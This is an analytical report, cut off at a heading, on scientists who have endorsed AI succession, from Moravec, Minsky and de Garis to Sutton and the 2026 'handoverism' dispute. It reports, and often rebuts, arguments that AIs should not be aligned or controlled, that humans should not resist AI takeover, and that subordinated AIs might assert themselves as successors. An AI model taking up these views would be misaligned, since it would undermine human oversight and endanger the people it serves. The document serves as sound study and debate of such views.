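# AI scientists who publicly endorse AI succession

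## What does it mean to endorse AI succession?

Richard Sutton is a computer scientist at the University of Alberta. He shared the 2024 Turing Award, the highest honour in computing, for helping to found reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward. In *The future of AI* (2026), a talk at the University of California, Los Angeles, Sutton offered a view of AI as the "inevitable next big step" in the history of the universe. If that is right, he said, people should embrace it "with courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

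AI succession means that artificial minds take over humanity's leading place in power and in shaping the future. Under this definition, humans might die out, live on under the care of machines, or join with the machines through implants or by copying their minds into computers. A successionist believes that succession would be good or that people should welcome it. Someone who only expects it to happen is not a successionist. Sutton is the most eminent scientist to welcome succession.

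Most talk of succession assumes superintelligence, meaning AI that is far more capable than humans at nearly every intellectual task. Superintelligence would not necessarily lead to succession, because such a system could keep following human instructions, much as a brilliant engineer may work for directors who cannot understand her calculations. Whether it would do so depends largely on alignment, the work of making an AI system pursue the goals and values people intend.

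### A prediction, an evaluation and a recommendation

People who discuss AI succession often conflate three claims: a prediction that it will happen, an evaluation that it would be good, and a recommendation that nobody should resist it or, in a stronger version, that people should help bring it about.

Sutton's abstract moves from the prediction to the recommendation with the words "in which case", but the prediction alone doesn't justify the recommendation. Everyone now alive will die, and few people embrace this with a sense of adventure. The evaluation could provide the missing support, and Sutton has given it elsewhere. NUS News, the news service of the National University of Singapore, reported a lecture in which he expected superintelligent agents to take several decades to build and called the outcome an "unalloyed good" for the world. He therefore holds the prediction, the evaluation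 and the recommendation, and a critic may dispute any of the three.

Many people who warn of an AI takeover accept the prediction that AI will replace humans, or something close to it, but don't endorse that outcome. Andrew Critch, an AI researcher who has worked on AI risk for more than a decade, is a clear example. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he put humanity's chance of surviving the development of AI at around 15%. He gave about a 35% chance that humanity dies out because people lose control of one of the first AI systems with general abilities. He gave another 50% to a slower process, in which machines take over one industry after another until the economy no longer needs humans, who then die out from pollution, exhausted resources or war. Critch asked readers to treat the number as something they could change. He co-founded a healthcare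 company partly because healthcare serves people and machines don't need it.

Others make a weaker prediction. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano wrote of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term", and said he was joining because he hoped to reduce that risk. Someone who thinks a takeover is 10% or even 85% likely can sensibly spend a career trying to make it less likely. Only someone who thinks it will certainly happen, whatever anyone does, has grounds for calling resistance pointless, and even pointless resistance isn't necessarily wrong.

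Some people in the industry seem to have reached roughly that state of mind without any enthusiasm. In *Handing over humanity* (2026), Ruxandra Teslo quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects a (hopefully benevolent) AI to rule over people permanently. He told her this was not his preferred outcome, but he thought nobody could now stop superintelligence, and he most feared that everyone might die.

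Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, believes AI developers generally share this mood. He named it in the title of *The Silent Consensus* (2026), an essay adapted from his Harvard lecture and published as his personal view. He told the Harvard audience that the consensus exists because "people share the intuition that it is inevitable", not because they agree it is good. Ball also disputes that it is inevitable. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects "Silent Consensus" That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he argued that if someone had described today's AI to believers in the consensus five or ten years ago, they would probably have expected far more unemployment than there is. He granted that he could be wrong, for instance if companies run by AI start to beat those run by humans.

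A person can also think succession would be good without expecting it or wanting anyone to pursue it. A philosopher might believe that a galaxy of wise and happy machines would be better than anything humans will manage, but doubt that engineers will ever build such machines and object to their trying while billions of people want no such thing. An economist might consider superintelligence a fantasy and hate succession if it came, but still oppose every measure against it because he thinks the measures would give governments too much power.

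| Who | Will it happen? | Would it be good? | Should people let it happen, or help? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Critch | Probably | No | No |
| The imagined philosopher | No | Yes | No |
| The imagined economist | No | No | Yes |
| The employee whom Teslo quotes | Yes | No | Sees no way to stop it |
| Sutton | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Sutton makes the economist's kind of argument in his own abstract, where he urges people to avoid "centralized control based on fear/safety" and to seek decentralized cooperation, both in human politics and with AI. A reader could fully agree with this and still think the part about the development of the universe was nonsense.

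Different evidence bears on each claim. Faster progress in AI research makes the prediction more credible but has no bearing on whether the machines would have lives worth living. Proof that AI systems can be conscious would give the evaluation some support, but it would not help settle who may make such a decision on behalf of everyone else.

### How the word "successionist" came into use

The term "successionism", in its present sense, dates back at least to Critch's essay on healthcare, posted on 12 October 2024. He used it, "for lack of a better term", to mean foreseeing that machines will lead to human extinction within our lifetimes and accepting that.

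Critch's successionists need not think that machines deserve to replace humanity. Some are only selfish people who expect to die anyway and care more about their own goals, or their tribe's, than about what becomes of humanity. Others pursue a short-term aim and ignore the consequences. He also lists people who think humanity deserves punishment for what it has done to other species and past cultures, people who would sacrifice it for a transhumanist future, in which technology remakes human nature, and people who have fallen in love with an AI. A last group sees AI systems as humanity's children and thinks it natural for the parents to die. Critch had met people who would give up humanity for the last of these reasons, and others who would do so for a transhumanist future. He disagreed with them, mainly because he saw no need to sacrifice anyone to develop AI.

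His essay also points out that the word "alignment" can be misleading. An AI system can obey its users faithfully and still help cause human extinction if those users do not mind extinction. Better control over machines would therefore not remove this danger, which comes from the people giving the orders.

A year later, there was a small literature on successionism. Jan Kulveit's *The Memetics of AI Successionism* (2025) uses the term for belief systems that present the replacement of humanity by AI as "some combination of desirable, heroic, or inevitable". This description again combines an evaluation ("desirable"), a prediction ("inevitable") and praise for people who act on the recommendation ("heroic").

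Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (May 2026) introduced the term to general readers. Its author, Sigal Samuel, defines AI successionists as people who think that AI is "our rightful heir — the next step in cosmic evolution". Because they believe AIs could become morally better than humans, they consider it wrong to suppress AIs or even to align them with human values. They think humanity should bring about its successor and hand the world over to it, even if that means human extinction. Samuel called the term relatively new and noted that not everyone at the New York symposium of sympathizers she was describing applied it to themselves.

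Samuel's definition and Critch's cover different people. A developer who accepts human extinction because he expects to get rich first is a successionist under Critch's definition but not under Samuel's, because he has no opinion about rightful heirs. Someone who wants AIs to lead while humans live on contentedly beside them could be a successionist under Samuel's definition but not under Critch's, because that person doesn't accept human extinction. The broad sense, in which a successionist is anyone who would welcome humanity losing its leading place, gives the same result as Samuel's definition in both cases. One critic of the broad sense, the philosopher Émile Torres, argues in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026) that the word draws attention away from people who want to become humanity's successors themselves.

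### Succession and handover

In the autumn of 2026 a related term, "handoverism", spread through the AI industry and then the press. It is the belief that humans should deliberately give AI lasting control over human affairs, usually with humans still alive and cared for. The essayist Scott Alexander contrasted it with successionism in October, as Michael Parekh reports in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?* (2026). In Alexander's view, successionists want AI to rule the Earth even if it tramples on human interests, which he says almost everyone in AI safety rejects. Handoverists still put human interests first, and suspect that aligned AIs in control would serve those interests best, an idea Alexander finds plausible.

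The two can overlap more than this suggests, since a handover that nobody could revoke would itself be a succession, with the leading place having passed to machines. Handoverists differ from successionists in their reasons. They want AI in charge for people's sake and would have to call the arrangement a failure if people fared badly under it. Successionists count what the AIs themselves are or achieve in its favour, and some think this would count even with no humans left. Teslo, who dislikes both ideas, doubts that the difference would be much comfort to people living through either. Under a handover, she writes, people would become the "comfortably maintained inhabitants" of a civilisation whose direction they no longer decide, and she finds it hard to see what democracy would mean there.

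The new word was soon subject to the old confusion between recommending AI succession and predicting it. On 16 November the venture capitalist Bill Gurley urged everyone thinking about AI to learn the word, in a post that had 136,000 views when Parekh reproduced it four days later. By Gurley's account, a good part of the AI community thinks people "should—or inevitably will" put AI in charge of the world.

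A public quarrel followed on 25 November. Madison Mills reported in *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026) that some employees of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to superintelligent systems. She linked this outlook to the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI work at Meta, had written that people "should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that Amodei has often argued for human control and that the company trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Amodei called it absurd to suggest he wanted to surrender human free will. He said AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes", as Amanda Castro reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (2026).

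Observers disagreed about the denial. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism* (2026), found it consistent with Amodei's other public statements. Connor Williams, in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* (2026), thinks readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other leaders at Anthropic have been much more explicit.

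Part of the disagreement is about delegation. Mills cites an interview in which Amodei said that society will want to turn "life-critical, safety-critical cases" over to AI. The usual argument for doing so is based on self-driving cars, and holds that people should drive less once the cars are shown to be safer. But a city that lets software drive its taxis can revoke the licences. Mowshowitz remarks that people already give AI some power to decide whenever they use a coding assistant. Delegation becomes handover when the AI's control is general and people cannot expect to recover it. Successionists welcome the machines for their own sake, but Mills attributes no such view to Amodei.

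Mowshowitz is not much reassured by the disavowals, though. He thinks most company leaders know how unwelcome a handover would be but have no workable alternative to one except not building superintelligence. If he is right, a person could sincerely reject a handover and still help bring it about.

### Who counts as a scientist who endorses succession

In this report, a scientist counts as publicly endorsing AI succession if they have done technical work in AI and have publicly, in their own name, welcomed succession or urged people not to prevent it. Predicting succession, even confidently, does not count as endorsing it.

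Sutton easily meets the criteria. Dwarkesh Patel, who interviewed him in September 2025, introduced him as the inventor of many of the main techniques of reinforcement learning. One of them is temporal-difference learning, in which a system uses each new estimate of future reward to correct its previous one. In the last part of the interview, Sutton gives his own views on succession to AI.

Daniel Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, openly endorses succession, but Vox describes him as an AI market researcher, so his views matter here as part of the wider movement. Over drinks after the symposium, a researcher from a major AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived. He reasoned that AI systems have learned from human writing, so in some sense the human spirit would live on. He may well have the technical record to count as an AI scientist, but Samuel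 does not name him because the organisers admitted her on condition that she quote only the keynote speakers by name.

That condition points to a weakness in the test. The guests knew that their view was taboo, and an employee with a career to protect presumably has more to lose by signing such a statement than a professor with a Turing Award. The scientists who endorse succession openly are therefore a poor guide to how many hold the view in private. They are still useful to study because they have argued for it publicly, under their own names, so other people can check and answer their arguments.

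## Which earlier AI researchers welcomed human obsolescence?

People predicted their own replacement by machines long before anyone had built an electronic computer. In June 1863 The Press, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, published *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter from the English writer Samuel Butler, who signed himself Cellarius. Butler applied the theory in Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, published less than four years earlier, to machinery. He wrote that pocket watches had developed from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks extinct. He asked what creature would rule the earth after humans, and answered that "we are ourselves creating our own successors". Humans would be to machines what horses and dogs are to humans, and would probably live better than before, because the machines would need them for feeding, repairs and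 reproduction. Butler then called for the destruction of every machine. The letter is at least half a joke, but AI researchers later used both its evolutionary story and its comparison with domestic animals seriously.

In 1965 the British mathematician I. J. Good argued that a machine that surpassed people at every intellectual task would also surpass them at designing machines. It could therefore design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion". He was not a successionist, because he wanted the first such machine to be docile enough to tell people how to control it. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, took up the idea in *Technological Singularity* (1993) and expected the new world to differ from the human past as much as humans differ from the lower animals.

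Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, has a reputation for welcoming human obsolescence, but the evidence is weak. It comes from Anthony Liversidge's *Profile of Claude Shannon* (1987), an interview for the science magazine Omni. Asked whether robots could be friends of people, Shannon said he thought so, and that he could imagine a time "when we will be to robots as dogs are to humans". A popular version of the quote, in TechRadar's *Quote of the day by tech pioneer Claude Shannon*, adds that he is "rooting for the machines". This would make the prediction an endorsement, but the words are not part of that answer. John Horgan, who visited Shannon in 1989, reported in Scientific American's *Profile of Claude Shannon, Inventor of Information Theory* that Shannon thought machines could think but doubted they would take over.

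### Hans Moravec's "mind children"

Hans Moravec, who directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University, made a book-length case for succession in *Mind Children* (1988). The prologue describes a "postbiological" world in which humanity has been "usurped by its own artificial progeny". Moravec wrote that the machines of his day still needed the care that parents give a newborn, but that within a century they would grow into something beyond anything people know. He had written about intelligent machines since at least 1976, when he drafted *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* at Stanford.

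Moravec called the machines children because they would inherit human culture. People pass on both genes and culture, and culture changes much faster. In *After Life* (1989), he argued that once artificial minds match human ones, culture can "break free of its limiting Darwinian roots" and carry on without genes. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum translated the book's best-known passage for an Austrian audience in a hostile lecture, *Künstliche Intelligenz als Endlösung der Menschenfrage* (1990). In that passage, people benefit from the machines' work for a while. Then the children leave to seek their own fortunes, and humanity, like an aged parent, silently disappears. Moravec thought very little would be lost, because the machines could remember almost everything about us.

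Individual people might not have to disappear. *Mind Children* describes an imagined operation in which a robot surgeon scans a thin layer of a conscious patient's brain and writes a program that simulates every neuron in it. The patient can press a button to switch between the living tissue and the simulation. Once the two feel the same, the surgeon removes that layer and starts on the next, until the skull is empty and the mind runs on a computer. In a gentler version, surgeons put a computer between the two halves of the brain, where it learns to interpret the signals passing between them and gradually adds thoughts of its own.

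These procedures preserve the patient only if Moravec was right that a person is the pattern and process going on in the head and body, and that the material supporting it doesn't matter. He called the rest "mere jelly". Replacing the brain gradually doesn't prove that the patient survives, since small changes can add up to a large one, as when a man goes bald one hair at a time. It does make Moravec's view easier to accept, because the patient doesn't seem to die at any single step.

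### The forecast and how it fared

Moravec based his dates on the retina, the sheet of nerve cells at the back of the eye. In *The Age of Robots* (1993), he explained that the retina was the best understood large circuit in the human nervous system, and that it detects edges and movement, as robot vision programs do. He used this comparison to estimate that a computer would need to perform a billion calculations per second to do the retina's job. He then scaled this up to the whole brain and got ten trillion.

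Computing speed had grown a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century. In *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), Moravec estimated that it would take a million personal computers to match one brain. At that rate, a millionfold improvement would take forty years, which points to the mid-2030s. A tenfold error in the estimate of the brain would move the date by less than seven years.

He did not think fast hardware would be enough. Computers of the time could play grandmaster chess, but no robot could see and pick up the pieces as well as an ordinary person. Moravec explained this by evolution. Our ancestors had spent hundreds of millions of years getting better at seeing and moving, and perhaps a hundred thousand at abstract reasoning, so reasoning was the easier thing to imitate. He wanted engineers to follow evolution's order, and laid out four generations of robots:

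| Dates | Million instructions per second | Comparable animal | New ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2010 | 1,000 | Reptile | Moving about and handling objects in ordinary rooms |
| 2010–2020 | 30,000 | Mammal | Learning from success and failure |
| 2020–2030 | 1,000,000 | Primate | Rehearsing actions in a simulated world |
| 2030–2040 | 30,000,000 | Human | Reasoning about that world |

He later raised his estimate for the brain to 100 trillion instructions per second, the figure he used in *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*. He still predicted in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998) that cheap machines would reach brain speed in the 2020s. Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots* (2008) gave the more cautious date of 2050 for robots that would start to rival human intelligence.

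Moravec found support in chess for his estimate of human processing power. Deep Blue, the computer that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, had about a thirtieth of that power by his measure, he wrote in *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Chapter 3*, material for his second book, *Robot*. He thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about the same fraction of his brain's power to chess, but nobody had measured that fraction.

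The economist Robin Hanson questioned the link between hardware and progress in an exchange published by the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (1998). If progress depended on the speed of the typical researcher's computer, he wrote, one could accelerate it by giving supercomputers to a few researchers and firing all the rest. Moravec had argued that most human intelligence is unconscious and needs trillions of operations a second, as well as a vast store of accumulated knowledge. Companies later did roughly what Hanson had suggested, apparently as a reductio, when they built large language models by giving supercomputers to a few researchers.

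Moravec's hardware forecast has held up well. The fastest graphics cards for home computers now perform around 100 trillion arithmetic operations per second, in the decade he named. Arithmetic operations aren't quite the same as instructions, but they are close enough for this comparison. His timetable for robots was much less accurate. He expected general-purpose household robots between 2000 and 2010, but robots that could take over an ordinary family's housework were still under development in 2026, even though AI systems were proving new theorems by then.

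Moravec's observation about seeing and reasoning, now known as Moravec's paradox, was a better guide than his timetable. He expected reasoning programs to improve separately in the meantime, but thought they would understand language more deeply once they could draw on robots' experience of the physical world. The publisher's description of *Mind Children*, reproduced by the Social Science Research Council, called mobility the critical factor. Language models, however, advanced considerably by learning mainly from text.

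### Why Moravec thought it would end well

Moravec expected humanity to have a "long, comfortable retirement" first. As robots took over farming and manufacturing, people would live by selling services to one another, and money would pile up with the owners of the robot companies. Voters would respond by taxing those companies and paying everyone a pension, and the retirement age would gradually fall towards birth. He didn't think idleness would do people much harm. He pointed out that hunter-gatherers in a good climate could live for several days on an afternoon's fishing or berry-picking.

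Moravec's plan depended on keeping the machines under strict control. Robots would never get the vote, and he saw little reason for qualms about holding even very superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", since engineers could build them to enjoy it. He wanted human rights and company law written into the software of every robot corporation, modeled on the laws that stop robots from harming people in Isaac Asimov's stories. Law-abiding corporations would join forces against any that went rogue. He admitted that some might find "creative interpretations of the laws", which would require a period of tuning. He mentioned this tuning only briefly, though it is much of what researchers now call alignment.

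Moravec saw this arrangement as temporary, though many present-day successionists, who object to suppressing AIs, would find it appalling. The programmer Hal Finney recalled in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans* (1997) that Moravec expected AIs in space to leave the earth alone for some time. In *Robot* (1999), Moravec advised people to give their mechanical offspring every advantage and to bow out once they could no longer contribute.

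He was cheerful about this for two reasons. The machines would preserve what he valued in people, and they would do things people never could, eventually turning "coarse physical nature" into "fine-grained purposeful thought". The second reason would hold even if uploading proved impossible, but it requires the reader to care more about thought in general than about the people who are thinking now.

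### Marvin Minsky and the end of "us" and "them"

Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, adopted Moravec's phrase in *Will Robots Inherit the Earth?* (1994), an article for Scientific American. He began by noting that the average life span had risen from about 22 years in ancient Rome to about 75, but the maximum had stayed near 115. To live longer, people would need to replace their worn-out parts. Hearts would be easy to replace because they are "merely clever pumps", but someone who received a new brain would lose the knowledge that made them who they were. Minsky proposed extending the brain instead, perhaps through millions of microscopic electrodes in the bundle of nerves that joins its halves, and eventually replacing every part of it.

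Minsky thought a replacement brain would need to hold surprisingly little knowledge. Thomas Landauer, of Bell Communications Research, had reviewed experiments on how well people remember texts, pictures, music and nonsense syllables, and found that nobody could keep learning at more than about two bits per second. At that rate, a person who studied twelve hours a day for a century would learn about three billion bits, less than a compact disc holds. Minsky conceded that the experiments did not much resemble real life, but he saw no reason why skills such as painting or skiing should require much more. He also thought a replacement brain could work a million times faster than a human one, so that half a minute would feel like a year.

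Minsky disliked the question of whether machines would replace people, because he saw little sense in talking about "us" and "them". He preferred Moravec's term for the machines, "mind-children". He concluded that robots will inherit the earth, "but they will be our children". He added that we owe our minds to all the creatures that took part in evolution, and must make sure their struggle doesn't end in "meaningless waste".

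Minsky's argument moves rather quickly from merger to replacement. A woman whose surgeons replaced her brain piece by piece might reasonably regard the result as herself. But Minsky also asked how many mind-children people should make and who should choose their attributes, which are questions about new beings. When he presented his ideas to several audiences, at least three quarters of the people seemed to think human lives were already long enough. He found this worrying, and suggested that people resigned to dying might be dangerous because they have little to lose. His scientist friends mostly wanted to live centuries longer so they could keep working.

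### Hugo de Garis and the artilect war

Hugo de Garis, born in Sydney in 1947, spent eight years in Japan trying to build an artificial brain and later led a similar project in China. In *The 21st. Century Artilect* (1990), he used the word "artilect", short for "artificial intellect", for a machine of godlike intelligence. In his book *The Artilect War* (2005), he predicts that humanity will split over whether to build artilects, leading to a war that kills billions.

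De Garis divided people into three camps. Cosmists want to build artilects and see this as humanity's destiny, and almost as a religion. Terrans want to stop them because artilects might exterminate humanity. Members of the third camp want to become artilects themselves by adding components to their brains. De Garis calls them Cyborgs, and Singularity Weblog's *Hugo de Garis on AI* calls them Cyborgists.

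In a later paper, also called *The Artilect War*, de Garis argues that the Terrans' position leads to war. He reasons that they can't wait until artilects exist, because by then they would lose, so they have to strike first and kill the Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists would expect this and arm themselves in advance. Before open war breaks out, he expects people to assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn down robot factories.

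His numbers are less persuasive. He estimated that the brain processes about 10<sup>16</sup> bits per second, and that a handheld device storing one bit on each atom could process 10<sup>40</sup>, a trillion trillion times as many. He expected such storage by about 2020, but no product on sale that year came close. He acknowledged that speed alone doesn't make a machine intelligent and hoped that neuroscience would supply the rest. He got his death toll by extending a curve through the Napoleonic Wars (1 million deaths), the First World War (20 million) and the Second (50 to 100 million). But no war in the sixty years between 1945 and his book's publication came close to the Second World War, so the curve had already failed by then. His political prediction has held up better than his numbers. In a 2001 draft of *The Artilect War*, he predicted that rivalry between the United States and China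 would stop either country from letting the other get ahead in intelligent weapons.

De Garis still sided with the Cosmists, and he explained why with a parable. An alien visits the earth three billion years ago, when it holds only bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into multicellular life. Plants, animals and Beethoven's Ninth will never exist. He expects the reader to call this a tragedy, even though the larger creatures that did evolve ate countless bacteria. He argues that refusing to build artilects would be a "cosmic tragedy" of the same kind, because people would be preventing works that they are too stupid even to imagine.

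The parable differs from the choice de Garis asks people to make. Bacteria had no plans that the alien would have to weigh against Beethoven, and they still exist in enormous numbers. The reader also already loves the Ninth Symphony, whereas de Garis asks people to risk everyone they know for achievements that he says they couldn't recognise.

Hugo de Garis thought succession would be good, but he was torn about it and did not claim the right to impose it. He described himself as privately Cosmist, in favor of building machines far more intelligent than humans, and publicly Terran, opposed to building them. He wrote that he was horrified by the prospect of being remembered as the "father of gigadeath". The Nazis had murdered his second wife's mother at Auschwitz. He wanted humanity to have the chance to stop the Cosmists if most people chose to, but he continued his own research because he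 thought the dangerous stage was decades away.

He dismissed the Cyborgs' hope of avoiding the conflict because it could work only if everyone upgraded at the same speed, and because Terrans would hate an artilect with a human face at least as much as any other. He thought a mother who added artilect components to her baby's brain would in effect have killed the baby, since almost none of its thoughts would be human. Moravec and Minsky had both relied on a merger like this to soften the prospect of replacement.

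De Garis also asked his audiences to vote on whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extermination. He had expected about 10% to say yes, but usually between 40% and 60% did. The voters had come to hear him and had just listened to his talk, so the votes are weak evidence of public opinion.

### Joseph Weizenbaum's reply

Weizenbaum recalled a seminar with Minsky around 1970 in which someone asked the participants where their loyalty would lie if human beings came into conflict with intelligence in the universe. By his account, everyone but him chose intelligence over humanity.

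Weizenbaum was a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, famous for ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. He had fled Nazi Germany with his Jewish family in 1936. He gave his lecture in Klagenfurt in February 1990. Its title means "Artificial intelligence as the final solution to the human question", a deliberate echo of the Nazis' phrase. He said that *Mind Children* had only made public what AI researchers had been discussing among themselves for 25 years, and that his colleagues could not see why it horrified him.

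Weizenbaum considered it impossible in principle to copy a person into a computer. What it means to feel a hand on one's shoulder, for instance, depends on whether the hand belonged to a lover or a policeman, and on having had a shoulder. But he thought feasibility was the wrong thing to argue about. After reading about 25 reviews of Moravec's book, he complained that every reviewer asked whether the plan would work and none saw what was wrong with wanting it. The reviewer for The New York Review of Books, for example, resisted the assumption that thinking is merely computation. Brad Leithauser touched on Weizenbaum's question of loyalty, at least in the title of his review, *No Loyalty to DNA*.

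Weizenbaum feared the idea even if no one ever built the robots. If people come to believe that they are only patterns of information and that machines will soon replace them anyway, he thought, even a nuclear war may seem less terrible. He expanded on this in a conversation with the media scholar Bernhard Pörksen, first published in German in 2000 and in English as *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence* (2023). He compared describing people as machines to the Nazis calling Jews vermin before murdering them. Both, he argued, destroy reverence for human beings and make their end seem bearable. He insisted that he was not calling Moravec a Nazi.

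The comparison is still unfair to Moravec, who did not propose killing anyone and wanted everyone to have a pension. But Weizenbaum had noticed a real assumption in Moravec's argument. Moravec expects readers to accept the disappearance of humanity because the valuable part will survive, which they can do only if they already agree that bodies and ordinary human lives are not the valuable part. Whether such talk makes people crueller is an empirical question, and Weizenbaum offered history and his own experience as evidence.

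Weizenbaum's explanation of the researchers' motives is much weaker. He suggested that they envied women's ability to bear children, noting that nearly all of them were men. Moravec's phrase "mind children" makes the suggestion understandable, but even if Weizenbaum was right, it has no bearing on whether Moravec's arguments are sound. Weizenbaum also told Pörksen that machines superior to people, if possible at all, would come only after many more generations, a forecast that looks likely to prove less accurate than Moravec's.

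### What the 2020s kept

The image of AI as humanity's child has lasted best. Sutton has quoted Moravec in arguing for succession, and the same image had persuaded some of the people Critch met. Moravec also wrote in 1993 that humanity might eventually produce a "worthy successor". Daniel Faggella, who organised the New York symposium, now uses that term for an AI valuable enough that its taking over from humanity would be acceptable. Sutton told the evolutionary story with little change in his Los Angeles talk.

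Successionists have largely dropped de Garis's war from their case, along with Moravec's plan to keep robots in servitude while humans live on pensions. Uploading has become less prominent, though it still has admirers in Silicon Valley. In *Are 'mind children' the future of reproduction?* (2026), Laura Spinney describes a dinner there at which the host told his guests, who all worked in AI, that theirs was the last generation that would need to think about having children biologically, because people could upload their minds instead.

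Successionists who have given up on uploading need another reason to think humanity would live on in its machines. Moravec had wanted to copy people's brains layer by layer, but the company researcher who spoke to Samuel after the symposium thought it was enough that the machines had learned from human writing.

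## What has Richard Sutton said about succession?

Richard Sutton has talked publicly about machines outlasting humanity since at least 2015. In a talk that year, quoted by the journalist Garrison Lovely in Jacobin's *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, Sutton asked his audience to suppose that "everything fails" and AI kills us all, and then asked whether it was so bad that humans were not "the final form of intelligent life in the universe". Asking this doesn't mean he hoped for or expected human extinction. But most researchers who bring up that possibility do so because they want to prevent it, while Sutton brought it up to suggest that people might mind it less.

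By 2022 Sutton was presenting minds greater than ours as something to aim for. In a keynote that year on what Alberta should strive for in AI, he wanted people to understand intelligence well enough "to create (or become) beings of greater intelligence", according to *Richard Sutton's AI Week Keynote* (2022), a summary from Amii, the Alberta research institute he advises. He thought this would change people's sense of self and of life and death. The words "or become" allow for merger, and Sutton has kept that possibility open. Three years later, he predicted to Dwarkesh Patel that the successors would be either digital intelligences or "augmented humans".

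### Toronto and Shanghai, 2023

In June 2023 Sutton spoke at a conference in Toronto, in a session with Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google. According to Mohammad Rashidujjaman Rifat's account for the host institute, *What is the future of AI alignment?*, Sutton thought it arrogant to presume that human goals are the best ones, and asked who would have the authority to define them. He also asked whether AIs must always be tools or servants, or whether some might be more like citizens. He argued that people live beside neighbours whose goals differ from their own, so AIs with their own goals need not come into conflict with us. He made an exception for self-driving cars, which he did not want to have their own goals. But he thought it would be unethical to treat powerful AIs as slaves, and suggested that AIs kept in an inferior position might eventually assert their place as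 our "successors".

In the same talk, Sutton urged people not to resist the rise of AI and to celebrate its achievements as an extension of their own civilisation. Listeners could have taken this as a plea to accept AIs as fellow citizens or as an announcement that AIs would replace humans, and Sutton seems to have meant some of both.

Agüera y Arcas remarked that history has almost no cases of smarter beings exterminating less smart ones. Rifat reports that Sutton agreed and said he wanted to find approaches that avoid dominance. Agüera y Arcas's claim is hard to accept, since humans have wiped out many species, including the dodo.

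A month later, in a Shanghai talk titled "AI Succession", he said that AI "could displace us from existence" and that "we should not resist succession". He had made the same recommendation in Toronto, but this time he also openly acknowledged the danger. To say both, he must at least believe that the risk of human extinction is not a good enough reason to resist.

Around this time, the author David A. Price came across a post on X in which Sutton asked why AI shouldn't be more powerful than people if it becomes smarter than they are, according to Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*. Price was surprised enough to interview Sutton later for The Wall Street Journal.

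Lovely also interviewed Sutton, who said in Jacobin that biological extinction was not the point because the light of humanity "can go on without meat humans". By light he meant our understanding, intelligence and perhaps consciousness. He did not include individual people, whom Moravec had hoped to save.

### Control and change, 2024 and 2025

In August 2024 Sutton appeared on Daniel Faggella's podcast, The Trajectory, in the second episode of a series about worthy successors, titled *Humanity Never Had Control in the First Place*. He made a similar point to Patel a year later. Most people have no influence over who controls the atom bombs or the nation states, he said, and even as a citizen he often feels that nation states are out of control. If so, an AI takeover would not take control away from most people, because they never had it.

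This fairly describes one person's influence, but people can have a good deal of control together that none of them has alone. A voter in Edmonton can't remove a government by herself, but governments do lose elections. An AI takeover that nobody could reverse would end that shared control too.

Sutton received the Turing Award in March 2025 and spent much of the following year giving talks. His first large public talk after the award, *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025), combined a technical idea with a philosophical one. The era of experience, which comes from a paper he wrote with his former student David Silver, is a period in which AI systems learn from their own interactions with the world instead of from human data. The age of design is Sutton's name for the stage of cosmic history that he thinks AI will begin.

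On 6 June he gave the lecture in Singapore in which he called the outcome of AI development an "unalloyed good", speaking to almost 600 people in the hall and more than 4,000 online. According to NUS News' *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he expected superintelligent agents that could design and replicate things without prompting to take longer to build than others. Much of the lecture was about politics. He thought many calls for AI safety were really calls for centralised control, and he asked his audience to resist them.

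He went further at the opening of a technology conference in Shanghai on 11 September, saying that fear of AI was exaggerated and that "certain organizations and people that benefit from it" were stoking it. People who benefit from the fear may still be right to be afraid. The Shanghai government's *AI fear exaggerated* (2025) also records his four-step argument that power will pass to the most intelligent agents. Sutton ended by asking people to embrace AI with courage, pride and a sense of adventure.

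Patel published his interview with Sutton two weeks later, on 26 September. Sutton repeated his four-step argument that succession is inevitable. Patel accepted all four steps, so they discussed how people should feel about succession. Sutton thought this depended largely on how good people think the present is. He thinks it is "pretty bad" and that humanity's record is far from perfect, even if it is the best there has been, so he is open to change.

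Patel replied that a Russian in the early 1900s might reasonably have wanted to be rid of the tsar, but should still have asked what kind of change would follow before supporting it. This is a good answer, because being unhappy with the present is a reason to look for something better, but not a reason to accept any change, such as the Bolshevik Revolution. Sutton granted that people should be concerned about the future and try to make it good, but he also wanted them to avoid feeling entitled to always have things their way because humans were here first. He suggested that they put their effort into their own goals and families, which they can control much better than the universe.

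Patel then compared AIs to children, saying parents can raise a child to be honest and to refuse harmful requests without planning the child's career. Sutton responded by asking that any change be "voluntary rather than imposed on people", which he called a very important point.

### The talks of 2026

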